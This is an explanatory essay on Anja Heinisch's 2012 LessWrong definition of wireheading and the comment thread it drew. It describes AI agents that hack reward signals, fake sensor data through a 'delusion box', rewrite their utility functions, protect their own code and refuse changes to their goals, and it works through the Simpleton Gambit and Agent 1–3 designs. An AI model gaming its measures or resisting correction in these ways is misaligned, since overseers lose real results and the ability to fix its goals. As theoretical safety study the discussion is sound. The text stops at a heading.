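# “A Definition of Wireheading” (2012): Telling Counterfeit Utility from a Real Change of Goals

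## What wireheading meant, and how the 2012 post defined it

Wireheading originally meant electrically stimulating the brain's reward centres through an implanted wire. From 1969 on, Larry Niven's science fiction included "wireheads", people with such an implant who usually die because they neglect everything else. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the word to machines that score highly on their own measure of success without achieving what that measure was meant to track. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry from the forum LessWrong, gives the narrow sense first and then a wider one that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling directly and missing what we value.

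On 27 November 2012, Anja Heinisch tried to define the wide sense of wireheading precisely in a LessWrong post, "A definition of wireheading", which she signed "Anja". Her companion post, *Universal agents and utility functions*, gives her full name and introduces her as the new visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the director told supporters that the institute would spend a much larger share of its money on research from 2013.

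LessWrong's readers had been arguing about wireheading for years. Some said they would accept permanent bliss immediately if offered it, while others thought it hardly different from being shot. Heinisch could find no consistent definition of the term. She wondered how much of the debate was only about what the word meant, as may be true of the old quarrel over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is near. So she looked for a definition that would capture what people already had in mind, and asked readers to send her cases that it missed.

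### Four examples

Heinisch's first example is a caged laboratory rat with electrodes in its head, pushing a lever every five seconds. The current from the electrodes acts as a reward signal, a quantity that an agent perceives from outside and is driven by its nature or training to increase. Her second example is drugs. People usually mention heroin, but she thinks a better case is soma, the harmless pill in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that makes everyone around the user seem kind and good-looking.

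Heinisch takes her third case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an experience machine that gives its user a perfectly pleasurable virtual life until death. Most people recoil from the offer, but Heinisch quotes the cartoonist Zach Weiner, whose speaker makes a noble speech about preferring reality, then accepts on hearing that the machine exists. The machine corrupts the user's world model, which is their internal picture of how things are and what their actions would do.

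The last example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any intellectual work, that can tamper with its own utility function. A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome or history a number based on how good it is for the agent. The AGI rewrites this rule so that it always returns the highest possible number, then starts enlarging the range of numbers its computer can represent.

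Reward signals and utility functions are easy to confuse because both give an agent a number to maximise. In the companion post, Heinisch illustrates the difference with a man called Bob, who rewards a machine by pushing a button. A clever enough machine may further Bob's goals, but it may also threaten him, deceive him or find somebody else to push the button. The reward comes from outside the machine and counts the same whatever the reason for it. A utility function can instead refer to patterns in the world, such as whether Bob is well, provided that somebody can specify those patterns in advance, which she calls the really hard question.

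Her account of the rats needs some correction. She writes that Peter Milner and James Olds applied current to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain, and that the animals went on seeking it until they starved. Olds and Milner's 1954 paper is titled *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, and the septal area is a neighbouring structure. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, nobody definitively verified where the very first rat's electrode ended, though x-rays suggested a spot in or near the septal area.

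The starvation is more doubtful, because the strength of the effect depended so much on where the electrode was placed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a box in which stepping on a pedal gave the rat a shock to its own brain of at most half a second. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. With electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, rates of 5,000 an hour were common. Rats wired in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat wired in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all twenty-four, which Olds took for genuine satiation. These results show exhaustion and sleep rather than death by starvation, but starvation is believable,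 since *Dopamine and Beyond*, another 2022 review, notes that rats will pursue the current in preference to food and water.

It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed pressing the lever. Olds took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, but later researchers separated "wanting" from "liking". The 2024 review *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* attributes this kind of lever pressing to wanting, which does not guarantee pleasure. LessWrong's readers knew the distinction. Heinisch's post links to *Are wireheads happy?*, in which a contributor called Yvain warned that someone could find a black-market brain surgeon and end up with only a fierce desire to keep the current on.

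### The definition

What the four examples share, Heinisch says, is an agent that produces "counterfeit utility", which may be worthless by the standard of some truer set of goals. To make that precise she first has to say what an agent is. Her answer is an algorithm that models what several possible actions would do to the world and performs the one that "yields the highest number according to some evaluation procedure". ("Number" replaced "value" after a reader objected that the word was value-laden.)

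Agency in this sense comes in degrees and grows with the quality of the agent's world model and of its evaluation. A rock has none, a bacterium that turns towards sugar has a tiny amount because it has a crude model of the sugar around it, and humans have a lot. Strength and equipment do not count, because Heinisch wants a definition that does not depend on the limbs or tools through which an agent acts. She cautions that a model's success at predicting what the agent will perceive next is a measure of its quality only while nothing interferes with perception. Somebody inside the experience machine may predict every coming sensation and still have little agency, because the predictions are about the machine's output rather than the world outside it.

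Real agents have limited computing power and cannot evaluate everything exactly, so they use a substitute utility function that is easy to compute, runs on the world model, and correlates reasonably well with the true one. The substitute is harmless as long as the correlation holds. Heinisch gives two biological examples: stimulation of the pleasure centre stands in for genetic fitness, and neurochemicals stand in for happiness. Her readers soon disputed whether fitness is anyone's true goal.

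Under the 2012 definition, an agent is wireheaded if it "systematically exploits some discrepancy" between its true utility, computed on reality, and its substitute utility, computed on its model of reality. An agent wireheads itself if it "(deliberately) creates or searches for such discrepancies".

Two things change at once between the first quantity and the second. The function changes, from true to substitute, and so does the thing it is applied to, from reality to a model. Heinisch does not write this out, but a line of algebra separates them. Let U be the true utility function, S the substitute, w the world and m the model. Then

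S(m) − U(w) = [S(m) − U(m)] + [U(m) − U(w)].

The first bracket is the error from using the wrong function, and the second is the error from having the wrong picture. An agent can exploit either, and a large total may come entirely from one of them.

The same division appears when Heinisch considers how a programmer would build such an agent. In theory, the agent picks the action a, from the set A of possible actions, that maximises u(h, a), where h is the history so far. A working program has to fetch the utility function from one place in memory and the history from another, then apply the first to the second. Both places are open to attack. Altering the stored function corrupts S, and altering the stored history corrupts m. These are only the two openings visible at a high level of description, and several layers remain between that level and the binary code. Heinisch expected mismatches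 between an AGI's purpose and its written specification to be fatal "with very high probability".

### A cleaning robot

Suppose a robot has ten dirty rooms to clean today, but two are locked, so it can clean at most eight. Its true utility is the number of rooms clean at the end of its shift, and its substitute utility is the number its internal list marks as clean.

| What happens | True function on the world, U(w) | True function on the model, U(m) | Substitute on the model, S(m) |
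|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cleans eight rooms and its sensors work | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| It cleans eight rooms, but sensors in the two locked rooms are stuck on "clean" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| It cleans nothing and marks all ten rooms clean on the list | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| It cleans nothing and rewrites the counting rule to return ten | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The stuck sensors create a gap of two, but the robot is mistaken rather than wireheaded. The two phantom rooms add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect its choices, and it works exactly as it would have with good sensors. A bad model can do serious harm without anybody exploiting it. Hibbard (2013) gives a starker example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, where a man mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

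Editing the list is wireheading in both senses of the definition, since the robot creates the gap and then exploits it. Whether the robot would choose to edit depends on how it ranks its options. If it ranks them by what the list will show at the end of the shift, editing scores ten and cleaning scores eight. If it uses its present model to predict how many rooms will actually be clean, editing scores zero. The last row of the table shows the attack on the stored function, in which the list stays accurate throughout.

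Unlocking the two doors makes the second row harder to judge. The robot now passes two dirty rooms every day because its list marks them as clean. An onlooker could not tell whether the fault had misled the robot or the robot had found the fault and was taking advantage of it. Presumably the definition relies on "systematically exploits" to distinguish the two cases, but Heinisch does not define the phrase. One reasonable test would be to tell the robot about the fault and see whether it reports the sensors or leaves them alone.

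An agent can also meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. If a technician installs a button that marks every room clean and the robot presses it each morning, the robot is wireheaded even though it neither created the gap nor looked for it.

### The examples under the definition

Olds's rats are like the robot with the button, because the experimenters put the electrode in. A rat's picture of its cage need not be false either, since it steps on the pedal and the current comes. Any gap must therefore lie in the function, and finding it requires knowing the rat's true utility. The only candidate the post offers is genetic fitness. If the true utility is instead whatever the rat is most strongly moved to do, there is no gap, so the example that gave wireheading its name fits the definition rather badly.

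The heroin example shows the same weakness in the definition. The definition covers a user who neglects a family he cares about, because he is exploiting a gap between how he feels and what he values, but it does not obviously cover a user who wants only the feeling. Soma fits more clearly, since it distorts the user's view of other people as well as his mood.

The experience machine fits the definition well at the moment of entry. Someone who cares about real friends and real work, but enters to get the sensation of both, deliberately creates a gap between his model of the world and the world itself. Once inside, he no longer knows of any gap to exploit, and by Heinisch's account he is barely an agent. Someone whom others put into the machine while he slept would be a victim of bad sensors, like the robot with the locked rooms.

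An AI that resets its utility function is the purest case of a corrupted function, because its world model can remain flawless. But after the reset, the machine has only the new function, which is fully satisfied. Someone can call the result counterfeit only by appealing to the function the AI had before or to what its makers intended.

Heinisch also suggests milder candidates: self-serving bias, confirmation bias, and rationalising to relieve the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. These fit the definition better than the rats do. A man who persuades himself that a failed project went well has raised his score by editing his list. He rarely does this on purpose, which may be why "deliberately" is in brackets in the definition.

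### The delusion box

A year earlier, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) had analysed the attack on the world model mathematically. The paper studies idealised agents patterned on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an uncomputable agent that learns any computable environment and maximises reward. The agent's surroundings consist of an ordinary inner environment and a delusion box, which every observation must pass through before it reaches the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to output any observation the agent chooses.

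They then work out what four kinds of agent would do. They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving the word "proof" for stricter cases. The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is a reward between 0 and 1 contained in its observations, so it sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever.

The goal-seeking agent gets one unit of utility when its observations show that it has reached its goal. (Heinisch summarizes the agent as earning a unit every time, but in the paper it can reach the goal only once.) Each step of delay halves what the goal is worth, so the agent prefers faking the evidence whenever that is quicker than doing the work. If the fake takes three steps and the work takes eight, a probability of 2³⁻⁸, or one in 32, that the box exists is enough to make faking worthwhile.

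A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by correctly guessing its next observation, programs the box to emit something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent refrains from using the box, because it wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can learn nothing new about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau separately defined a related agent whose utility is the logarithm of one over the probability it had given to an event. In base 2, an event to which it had given one chance in eight is worth three units.

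For the reward-maximising agent Ring and Orseau also calculate how sure it must be that a box exists before it acts on the belief. Let p be that probability and r the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box yields a reward of 1 if the box is real, and at worst nothing if it is not, so the value of trying is at least p. Leaving the box alone yields r if the box is real. If there is no box, the reward could be anything up to 1, so the value of abstaining is at most

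p·r + (1 − p)·1 = 1 − p(1 − r).

The agent will certainly use the box once p exceeds this amount. From p > 1 − p(1 − r) it follows that p(2 − r) > 1, and so

p > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An agent that earns nothing by honest work needs a probability of just over one half, while one that already earns 0.9 needs about 0.91, because it has less to gain. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the worst about a failed attempt and the best about a world without a box. If the agent still collected r after a failed attempt, any probability above zero would be enough.

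Heinisch calls the delusion box "essentially Nozick's experience machine for AI". The comparison fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which must replace their observations and so lose sight of the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward. It can leave its other observations unchanged and keep its knowledge of the world intact. Hibbard considered this agent precisely analogous to the wired rat and thought no analogy so exact was possible for agents without a reward signal. From the agent's own point of view, Ring and Orseau grant, "it is just doing its job", and only someone who knows what the reward was for can see the failure.

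An agent in this state may still act to protect itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified version of that setting, the best policy for a reward-maximiser with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because the perfect reward lasts only as long as the agent does.

Their rewards stop at 1, so these agents can improve only how long the reward lasts. Heinisch's last variant, which she calls the Utilitron, by contrast wireheads and then keeps raising its own maximum utility without end. Each additional bit of memory doubles the largest whole number a computer can hold, so the Utilitron always has a reason to build more memory, and it ends up turning the whole universe into storage for gigantic numbers.

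## The comment thread: whose utility is the true one?

Heinisch's request for missing examples drew 80 comments, and much of the disagreement was about the term "true utility". Her definition compares what an agent computes with its real goals, but gives no way to find out what those goals are. It also isn't obvious that they have to be the agent's own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong, thought the human examples and the AI examples were different in kind. When a human wireheads, one part of the personality, usually the one that values simple pleasure, gets what it wants at the expense of another part, which has desires about the outside world. An AI that seizes control of its reward has no such conflict between parts. It does exactly what its makers built it to do and is "wireheaded" only by the standard of what they intended.

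If he is right, a heroin addict's true utility is somewhere in the addict, while an AI's is in other people's minds. An addict may ask for help because part of him has lost something, but the AI has lost nothing and so has no reason to report a fault.

### Gliders

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could build a powerful AI that pursued a goal in the outside world if its utility function rated only histories of sense data. He illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Under this rule, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid.

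Suppose an AI made of such cells is supposed to fill its universe with gliders, but can perceive only the cells that touch its "screen". Yudkowsky challenged readers to find a quantity, computed from those cells alone, that corresponds to the number of gliders everywhere else. Counting the gliders that reach the screen would not work, because the AI could score well by building a small glider factory in front of the screen. The only solution he saw was to use the sense data to update a model of the whole grid and have the utility function count gliders in the model. Even then, he thought, plausible minor errors might reintroduce wireheading.

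A reader, Qiaochu_Yuan, could not see what it would mean for an AI to "want" gliders if it had no world model. Vladimir Nesov suggested reading "want" as a tendency to produce a lot of gliders in many environments. An AI built as a jumble of wires might have that tendency even if nobody could find a world model inside it.

The argument also affects Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which prefers the delusion box whenever faking is quicker. The commenter torekp pointed out that people don't usually mean a result defined by sense data when they talk about a goal. This agent's goal is to receive certain observations, so the box really does fulfill it.

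Tim Tyler, who had written several essays on wireheading, replied that every utility function works from sensory inputs and internal state, because an agent has no other information. That is true, but two functions that start from the same information can still rank the same futures differently. If the AI fakes the screen, a function that scores the screen rates that future highly, while a function that scores the model rates it low, provided the model represents the fakery. Tyler comes close to this distinction in his own essay *The Wirehead Problem*, where he imagines a superintelligence that is assigned to cool the planet and told to minimise the readings on a set of thermometers. It dips the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. He concludes that the machine needs a sophisticated understanding of what temperature is and how people measure it.

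### Saving the princess

Heinisch's companion post had replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over possible future observations. Alex Mennen replied with *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, warning that AIXI, given the chance, would hack its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. He proposed giving the agent a separate utility function for each environment it might be in. In this theory, each environment is a program that determines everything that happens inside it, including what the agent sees, so the agent can care about events it will never observe, such as gliders far from the screen.

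Heinisch took up his proposal in 2013. She first showed that it could express the same preferences as a single utility function. If P(e | h) is the probability that the agent is in environment e, given the history h, then the single function that leads to the same choices is in effect

u(h) = Σₑ P(e | h) · uₑ(h),

an average of the separate utilities weighted by how likely each environment is.

She then offered a proof that an agent of this kind will not build the delusion box if its designers have specified its utility function well. The proof assumes that a single action builds the box in some environments but not in others, and that the agent can take this action only at the last step. It also assumes that the designers were "smart enough to identify these environments" and gave a utility of zero to building the box in any of them. The agent therefore takes the action only if the action's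 effects in the other environments make it worth taking.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption about the designers. Suppose the agent thinks the action is equally likely to rescue somebody, worth 1, or to build a delusion box, worth 0. The alternative is a modest good deed worth 0.4 in either case. The action has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent takes it, and half the time it ends up with a delusion box it did not want. If the designers overlooked the delusion box environment and left its utility at 1, the action is worth 1 and the agent takes it even when it is almost certain to get the box.

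Heinisch was aware of the problem. She imagined designers who assign high utility to whatever they expect will save a damsel in distress, without foreseeing that the agent is much more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario than by being a hero. She thought the utility functions of Ring and Orseau's first three agents, all of which use the box, make this kind of oversight easy.

One reader further objected that if the real world is at least as complex as the AI, none of the programs the agent considers will match it exactly. The agent keeps the approximations that best predict its sense data, but there's no reason to expect those to get the utilities right. The proof also covers only attacks on the inputs. In AIXI's mathematics, the agent runs on a separate machine that nothing in the environment can affect, so it cannot represent the possibility of rewriting its own memory.

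### Utility over a learned model

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already worked out a way to make utility depend on a model that the agent learns for itself. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, divides the calculation into two steps. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history of actions and observations, which is the one that maximises

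P(h | q) · ρ(q).

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the history h, and ρ(q) is a prior that halves with every extra bit in the program. Call the winning program q₀. In the second step the agent computes utility from the internal states z that q₀ may have passed through, weighted by their probabilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z).

Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. Since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting, so he judges them reasonably happy. He infers this from what he has seen and heard, but he cares about the dogs themselves. If he watches a film, its false sights and sounds will update his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the dogs.

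Such an agent might leave its sensors alone because tampering with them doesn't bring about what it wants. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to a lamp in the next room being on, and 0 to it being off, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the lamp is on. It can press a switch that leaves the lamp on nine times out of ten, or rewire its light sensor to read "on" forever. Pressing the switch has an expected utility of 0.9. Rewiring has an expected utility of only 0.5, because the agent knows what it did to the sensor and learns nothing from the new reading. An agent that scored the reading itself would get 1 from rewiring and would prefer it.

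However, this depends on the agent's model being accurate. If the agent somehow came to believe that rewiring the sensor switches on the lamp, it would rewire the sensor and be satisfied. The goal itself has a second weak point. The designers cannot know in advance what the learned model will look like, so they have to supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photograph, for the agent to match against it. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the wrong thing matches, the agent may pursue a picture of a glider, which is the sort of minor error that worried Yudkowsky.

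Hibbard used two worked examples, but no general proof, to show that agents of this kind need not delude themselves. He granted that the approach would not work in arbitrary environments, but expected it to work in the physical world. In 2013 he added that the approach is a way to avoid wireheading if the delusion box is the right way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without reward signals. Tomasik (2014) is more cautious, arguing that agents with goals about the external world can also fake success, although many may be clever enough to see that faking would defeat their present goals.

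### Contraception, junk food and a wire in the brain

*Defining AI wireheading*, a later LessWrong post, treats human wireheading as clear and AI wireheading as puzzling, but readers in Heinisch's thread could not agree on the human cases.

One commenter remarked that by her definition practically everybody is already a wirehead, since people drink diet soda, eat junk food and have sex with birth control. The same commenter had seen that a man could hire a surrogate mother in India for $10,000, and asked why anyone would spend money on other things. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, also counts non-reproductive sex as counterfeit utility, alongside forged banknotes and cheating in exams.

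Heinisch answered that you are a wirehead in this sense if you consider your true utility function to be genetic fitness. This was sensible, but if fitness is not the true goal of a couple using contraception, it is hard to see why it should be the true goal of her rats.

AlexSchell supplied the distinction she needed. Humans carry out the adaptations evolution gave them rather than aiming at fitness themselves. A mother's love for her child is part of her utility function in its own right, even though natural selection shaped the brain structures behind it only because they increased fitness. The commenter Ghatanathoah connected this with Yudkowsky's argument. Natural selection is to humans roughly what programmers are to an AI, so contraception frustrates only the "purposes" of natural selection.

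The comparison proves more than Heinisch would have wanted. Joshua Fox and Ghatanathoah agreed that a "paperclipper", an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because its engineer specified its goal carelessly, is not wireheading, since it is doing what it really values. But a machine built to maximise its reward signal is also doing what it really values when it takes control of that signal. If the makers' intentions don't count, the definition excludes one of the standard AI examples. Counting them requires an explanation of why the programmers' purposes matter and natural selection's do not. The obvious explanation is that programmers are people who wanted something and didn't get it, but then the true utility is theirs, not the agent's.

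DanArmak asked Heinisch what makes a utility function "true". DanArmak said he could have electrodes implanted and sign a statement that wireheading optimises his true utility function, and asked whether that would mean he was not wireheading.

A commenter called brazil84 thought that any reasonable definition had to cover a person who puts a wire in his brain for pleasure, whatever else he wants. He argued for this through a series of cases, from sex with a lifelike robot, to a machine connected to the nerves of the sex organs, to a wire in the brain. Ghatanathoah replied that each step removes more of what people want from sex, such as love and companionship, until only the pleasure is left. By this account, someone who wants all of those things and settles for the wire is wireheading, but someone who really wants only the pleasure is not.

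Ghatanathoah invented Stan the Family Man to show what the definition does cover. Stan loves his family and is happy knowing they are safe, but he has come to believe that his happiness is the real goal and their safety only a means to it. A mad scientist called Master Menace kidnaps him and offers him two options. Stan can have his family killed and be brainwashed into believing they are alive, or have them given a billion dollars and be brainwashed into believing they are dead. Either way, he will forget the choice and never learn the truth. Stan picks the first option.

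Stan's model of the world is accurate when he chooses. He knows that his family will die, and his only mistake is in the utility function he applies, which scores his own happiness instead of their safety. His model of the world becomes false only after the brainwashing. The story works because Ghatanathoah stipulates what Stan truly values. A Stan who cared only about his own happiness would make the same choice, and the definition would not count it as wireheading.

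In Ghatanathoah's other example, a man loves sweets but believes nutrition is the only reason to eat, so he eats health food he hates. Oddly, the definition counts him as wireheading, but not the contented hedonist with a wire in his head. Another reader suggested that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could accuse people who follow strict moral rules of wireheading too, for mistaking useful rules of thumb for morality itself.

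When brazil84 asked how anyone could test what they truly want, a commenter called Kindly admitted that the answer is often not obvious even to the person themselves. Ghatanathoah suggested looking at which desires a person endorses and which feel alien to them, such as the craving of an addict who weeps as he injects himself. This is probably the most useful proposal in the thread, although Ghatanathoah conceded that the line between the two is blurred and that people sometimes endorse foolish ideals and are saved from them by their unwelcome desires.

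### The icky feeling and the utility of one

Another reader generalized the problem, arguing that some people are largely hedonists and that a hedonist who wireheads in the ordinary sense exploits no discrepancy. Many minds may not have utility functions, yet they can still wirehead or decline to. A further comment gave the example of an AI built to resemble a brain, without a hand-written utility function. Such an AI could presumably do things that everyone would call wireheading, but there would be no written goal to compare them with.

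Heinisch replied that human evaluation is a messy computation that we have little access to, but that a utility function, or several partial ones, can often describe it reasonably well. This works best when a person's preferences are roughly consistent, for example when someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. You don't need to know both functions exactly to notice a gap between them, because an "icky feeling" that you are acting against your true goals is enough.

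This view has some merit, since a person can notice that a friendship has gone wrong well before being able to say what friendship is for. *A Disciplined Way to Avoid Wireheading*, also on LessWrong, relies on a similar feeling, though it openly adopts as an axiom the importance of our sense that pulling the lever is bad.

The icky feeling is less reliable as a test. Elsewhere in the thread, replying to a reader who wanted to forbid an AI from changing its goals, Heinisch described such aversions as a hack that evolution has used on us. If so, the feeling is itself a substitute measure, and it may track fitness rather than what we value. It can also be a reaction to unfamiliarity. One commenter brought up the philosopher Felipe De Brigard's inverted experience machine, in which people learn that their life so far has been the simulation and have to decide whether to leave, and asked how much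 of our dislike of Nozick's machine is only a preference for the life we already have. Heinisch thought it made a lot of sense that people want to stay in touch with their past rather than with reality, although she had also inwardly applauded when the hero of *The Matrix* swallowed the red pill.

The revulsion is missing in the cases that matter most. The sincere hedonist doesn't feel it, and neither does an AI unless somebody builds it in. Tyler expected building it in to fail too, because a machine that felt revulsion at altering its own goals would have a motive to hire somebody else to alter them.

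Heinisch's second reply, which ended with a winking emoticon, was that if all else fails we can pretend the agent assigned a utility of 1 to the state of the world it actually brought about, w*, and 0 to every other state. This gives every agent a utility function, but it makes the definition of wireheading empty. U(w*) = 1 whatever the agent did, and no other action could have done better. If the substitute utility also runs from 0 to 1, then S(m) ≤ U(w*), so the agent can never credit itself with more utility than it truly has. The addict, Stan and the lever-pressing rat would all achieve perfect true utility, and nothing would count as wireheading.

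A usable account of true utility therefore has to allow that an agent can act against it. Defining true utility by Ghatanathoah's endorsed desires or by the makers' intentions allows this, but inferring it from whatever the agent did does not. Yampolskiy holds that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so for someone without a real goal, wireheading is as valid as any other activity.

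### Wireheading, pornography and counterfeits

Part of the dispute was about terminology. In a 2011 essay, Tyler had used "utility counterfeiting" as the general term and divided it into two problems. In the wirehead problem, the agent gets utility directly, like a machine that is supposed to find prime numbers but simply raises the counter that records them. In the pornography problem, the agent manipulates its sensory inputs. Tyler put both the experience machine and the delusion box in this second category. His division is close to the one between corrupting the function and corrupting the world model, and it usefully reserves "wireheading" for cases that resemble direct stimulation by a wire.

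Heinisch liked "utility counterfeiting" but pointed out that people on LessWrong already called the experience machine wireheading. She suggested "self-delusion" in place of "pornography problem". Tyler objected that a delusion is a belief held despite the evidence, and people who look at pornography know what they are seeing. Ghatanathoah thought pornography was a poor example anyway, because people value sexual pleasure for its own sake and get some of it from pornography.

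Joshua Fox proposed a finer classification, according to what the agent maximises:

| What the agent maximises | What it can hijack | Fox's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A number stored in its memory | The stored number | The Utilitron; something similar in Eurisko |
| A function it computes from its inputs or world model | The inputs, or any later step in the calculation | Drugs and electrical stimulation are related |
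| A reward from its maker or surroundings | The reward stream | None given |

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to discover useful rules and revise its own. One of its rules only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among those that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Fox's scheme is more useful to an engineer than Tyler's because it shows which part of a machine needs protecting. It applies less neatly to people, because Fox relates drugs and electrodes to the second row but then follows Yudkowsky in saying that human wireheading is a different thing, a conflict between parts of the mind.

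The philosopher David Pearce, who has long argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, wanted a more neutral word than "counterfeit". He compared pleasure with neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves and doesn't serve as a warning. Nobody would call such pain inauthentic, and its failure to signal an injury doesn't make it less bad. Why should bliss that signals nothing be any less good?

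The comparison is a strong objection to the view that pleasure is worthless unless it signals some success. It is a weaker objection to the formal definition, which refers only to a discrepancy and leaves open what the true utility is. If bliss is one of a person's real goals, the electrode does provide it, whereas Stan's family is still dead even though his happiness may also be real.

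## When is a change of goals wireheading?

Stan's mistake is easy to see because his values stay the same throughout his story. Heinisch's definition is harder to apply when goals change. In her example, an AGI resets its utility function. It is wireheaded if we judge it by the old function, but there is no discrepancy if we judge it by the new one.

The same problem arises with changes that nobody would object to. A programmer who corrects a mistake in a robot's goals also replaces one function with another, and the robot may then rate highly a world that its old function rated low. The correction looks like wireheading if we judge it by the old function, but if we judge by the new function instead, the AGI's case doesn't count as wireheading either. Heinisch's post offers no explicit test for telling the two cases apart.

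A commenter called devas proposed forbidding such changes. The AI would assign negative infinite utility to any action that modified its utility function or the prohibition itself, except for changes approved in advance. Devas admitted they had no idea how to specify the exceptions.

Heinisch doubted that anyone could specify the prohibition either, since nobody can list every sequence of actions that ends in a modified function. She pointed out that developers in cryptography almost always overlook some side-channel attack, even though their opponents are only human. She also did not want any part of an AGI to be unmodifiable. An AI that starts with Newtonian physics and discovers quantum mechanics has to restate its utility function in the new terms, "or it is left with gibberish".

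A simpler case is an AI whose makers told it to keep a room full of caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists thought carried heat. The AI then learns that heat is the motion of molecules and that caloric doesn't exist. It could rewrite its goal as keeping the room full of fast-moving molecules, which preserves the goal's purpose, or it could rewrite it so that every room counts as full. A ban on editing its utility function would prevent the good rewrite as well as the bad one.

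Another commenter, falenas108, thought a ban was unnecessary. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him willing to murder, because he doesn't want murders now, and an AI that cared about the real state of the world would refuse a new function for the same reason. A reader called Error wondered why such an AI would ever change its function at all. falenas108 replied that it almost never would, and that this was the point. This is reassuring only if the original goal is right, because the AI would also refuse to change a mistaken one.

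### Three agents and the Simpleton Gambit

In her companion post, which came first, Heinisch had already compared several ways for an agent to judge a future in which its goals will change. She pictures the goals as a display on a screen that may show something different at each step. Let uᵢ be the function the agent holds at step i, and hᵢ the history up to that step. The present step is k and the last step the agent considers is m. Slightly simplified, her three agents maximise these sums, taken from i = k to i = m:

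Agent 1: Σ uₖ(hᵢ)

Agent 2: Σ uᵢ(hᵢ)

Agent 3: Σ uₘ(hᵢ)

Suppose a theatre lover knows that from next year she will care only about golf. If she acts like Agent 1, she buys a ten-year theatre subscription, as if she would go on using it. Like Agent 2, she sees a play tonight and saves up for golf clubs. Like Agent 3, she skips the play to practise her swing.

Orseau and Ring had described a harder case in 2011. Their Simpleton Gambit offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a Simpleton, which takes the same default action at every later step. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* states that a utility-maximising agent would accept because it gets the highest possible utility. That is true if the prize is valuable by the agent's present standards, but then accepting is just a good trade. In Heinisch's version, the prize is a replacement function that gives every possible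 future the maximum score, so whether the agent accepts depends on which function it uses to judge the offer.

Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 1 plans as though nothing will change, so the offer matters to it only if its present function refers to the place in memory where that function is stored. Heinisch also considers a variant in which the agent will become a Simpleton whatever it does. Agent 1 then carries on as before, Agent 2 tries to get as much utility as it can in the one step it has left, and Agent 3 has no basis for choosing because all its options score the same.

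Agent 2 weighs the Gambit itself more carefully. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let L be what the agent would lose at the present step by accepting, n the number of later steps, and r the average utility per later step if it refuses. It accepts when

L < n(1 − r).

With r = 0.9 and five steps to go, accepting gains the agent 0.5 later, so an immediate loss of 0.6 is enough to make it refuse. With a hundred steps to go, the gain is 10, which outweighs any loss at a single step because that loss cannot exceed 1. Heinisch saw a resemblance to people, who sometimes choose bliss over the power to shape the future, especially if they have little to hope for anyway.

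Heinisch arrived at Agent 2 by elimination, because Agent 1 prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take and Agent 3 wireheads whenever it can. She invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2. One objected that it would steer itself towards big, easy utility functions whenever it could influence which one it would hold. Heinisch replied that she was pretty sure Agent 2 would take the Gambit, depending on the costs and the time remaining. An agent with a long life ahead of it would nearly always take the Gambit, so her preferred design is not much safer than Agent 3.

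### Agent 4 and the two-step game

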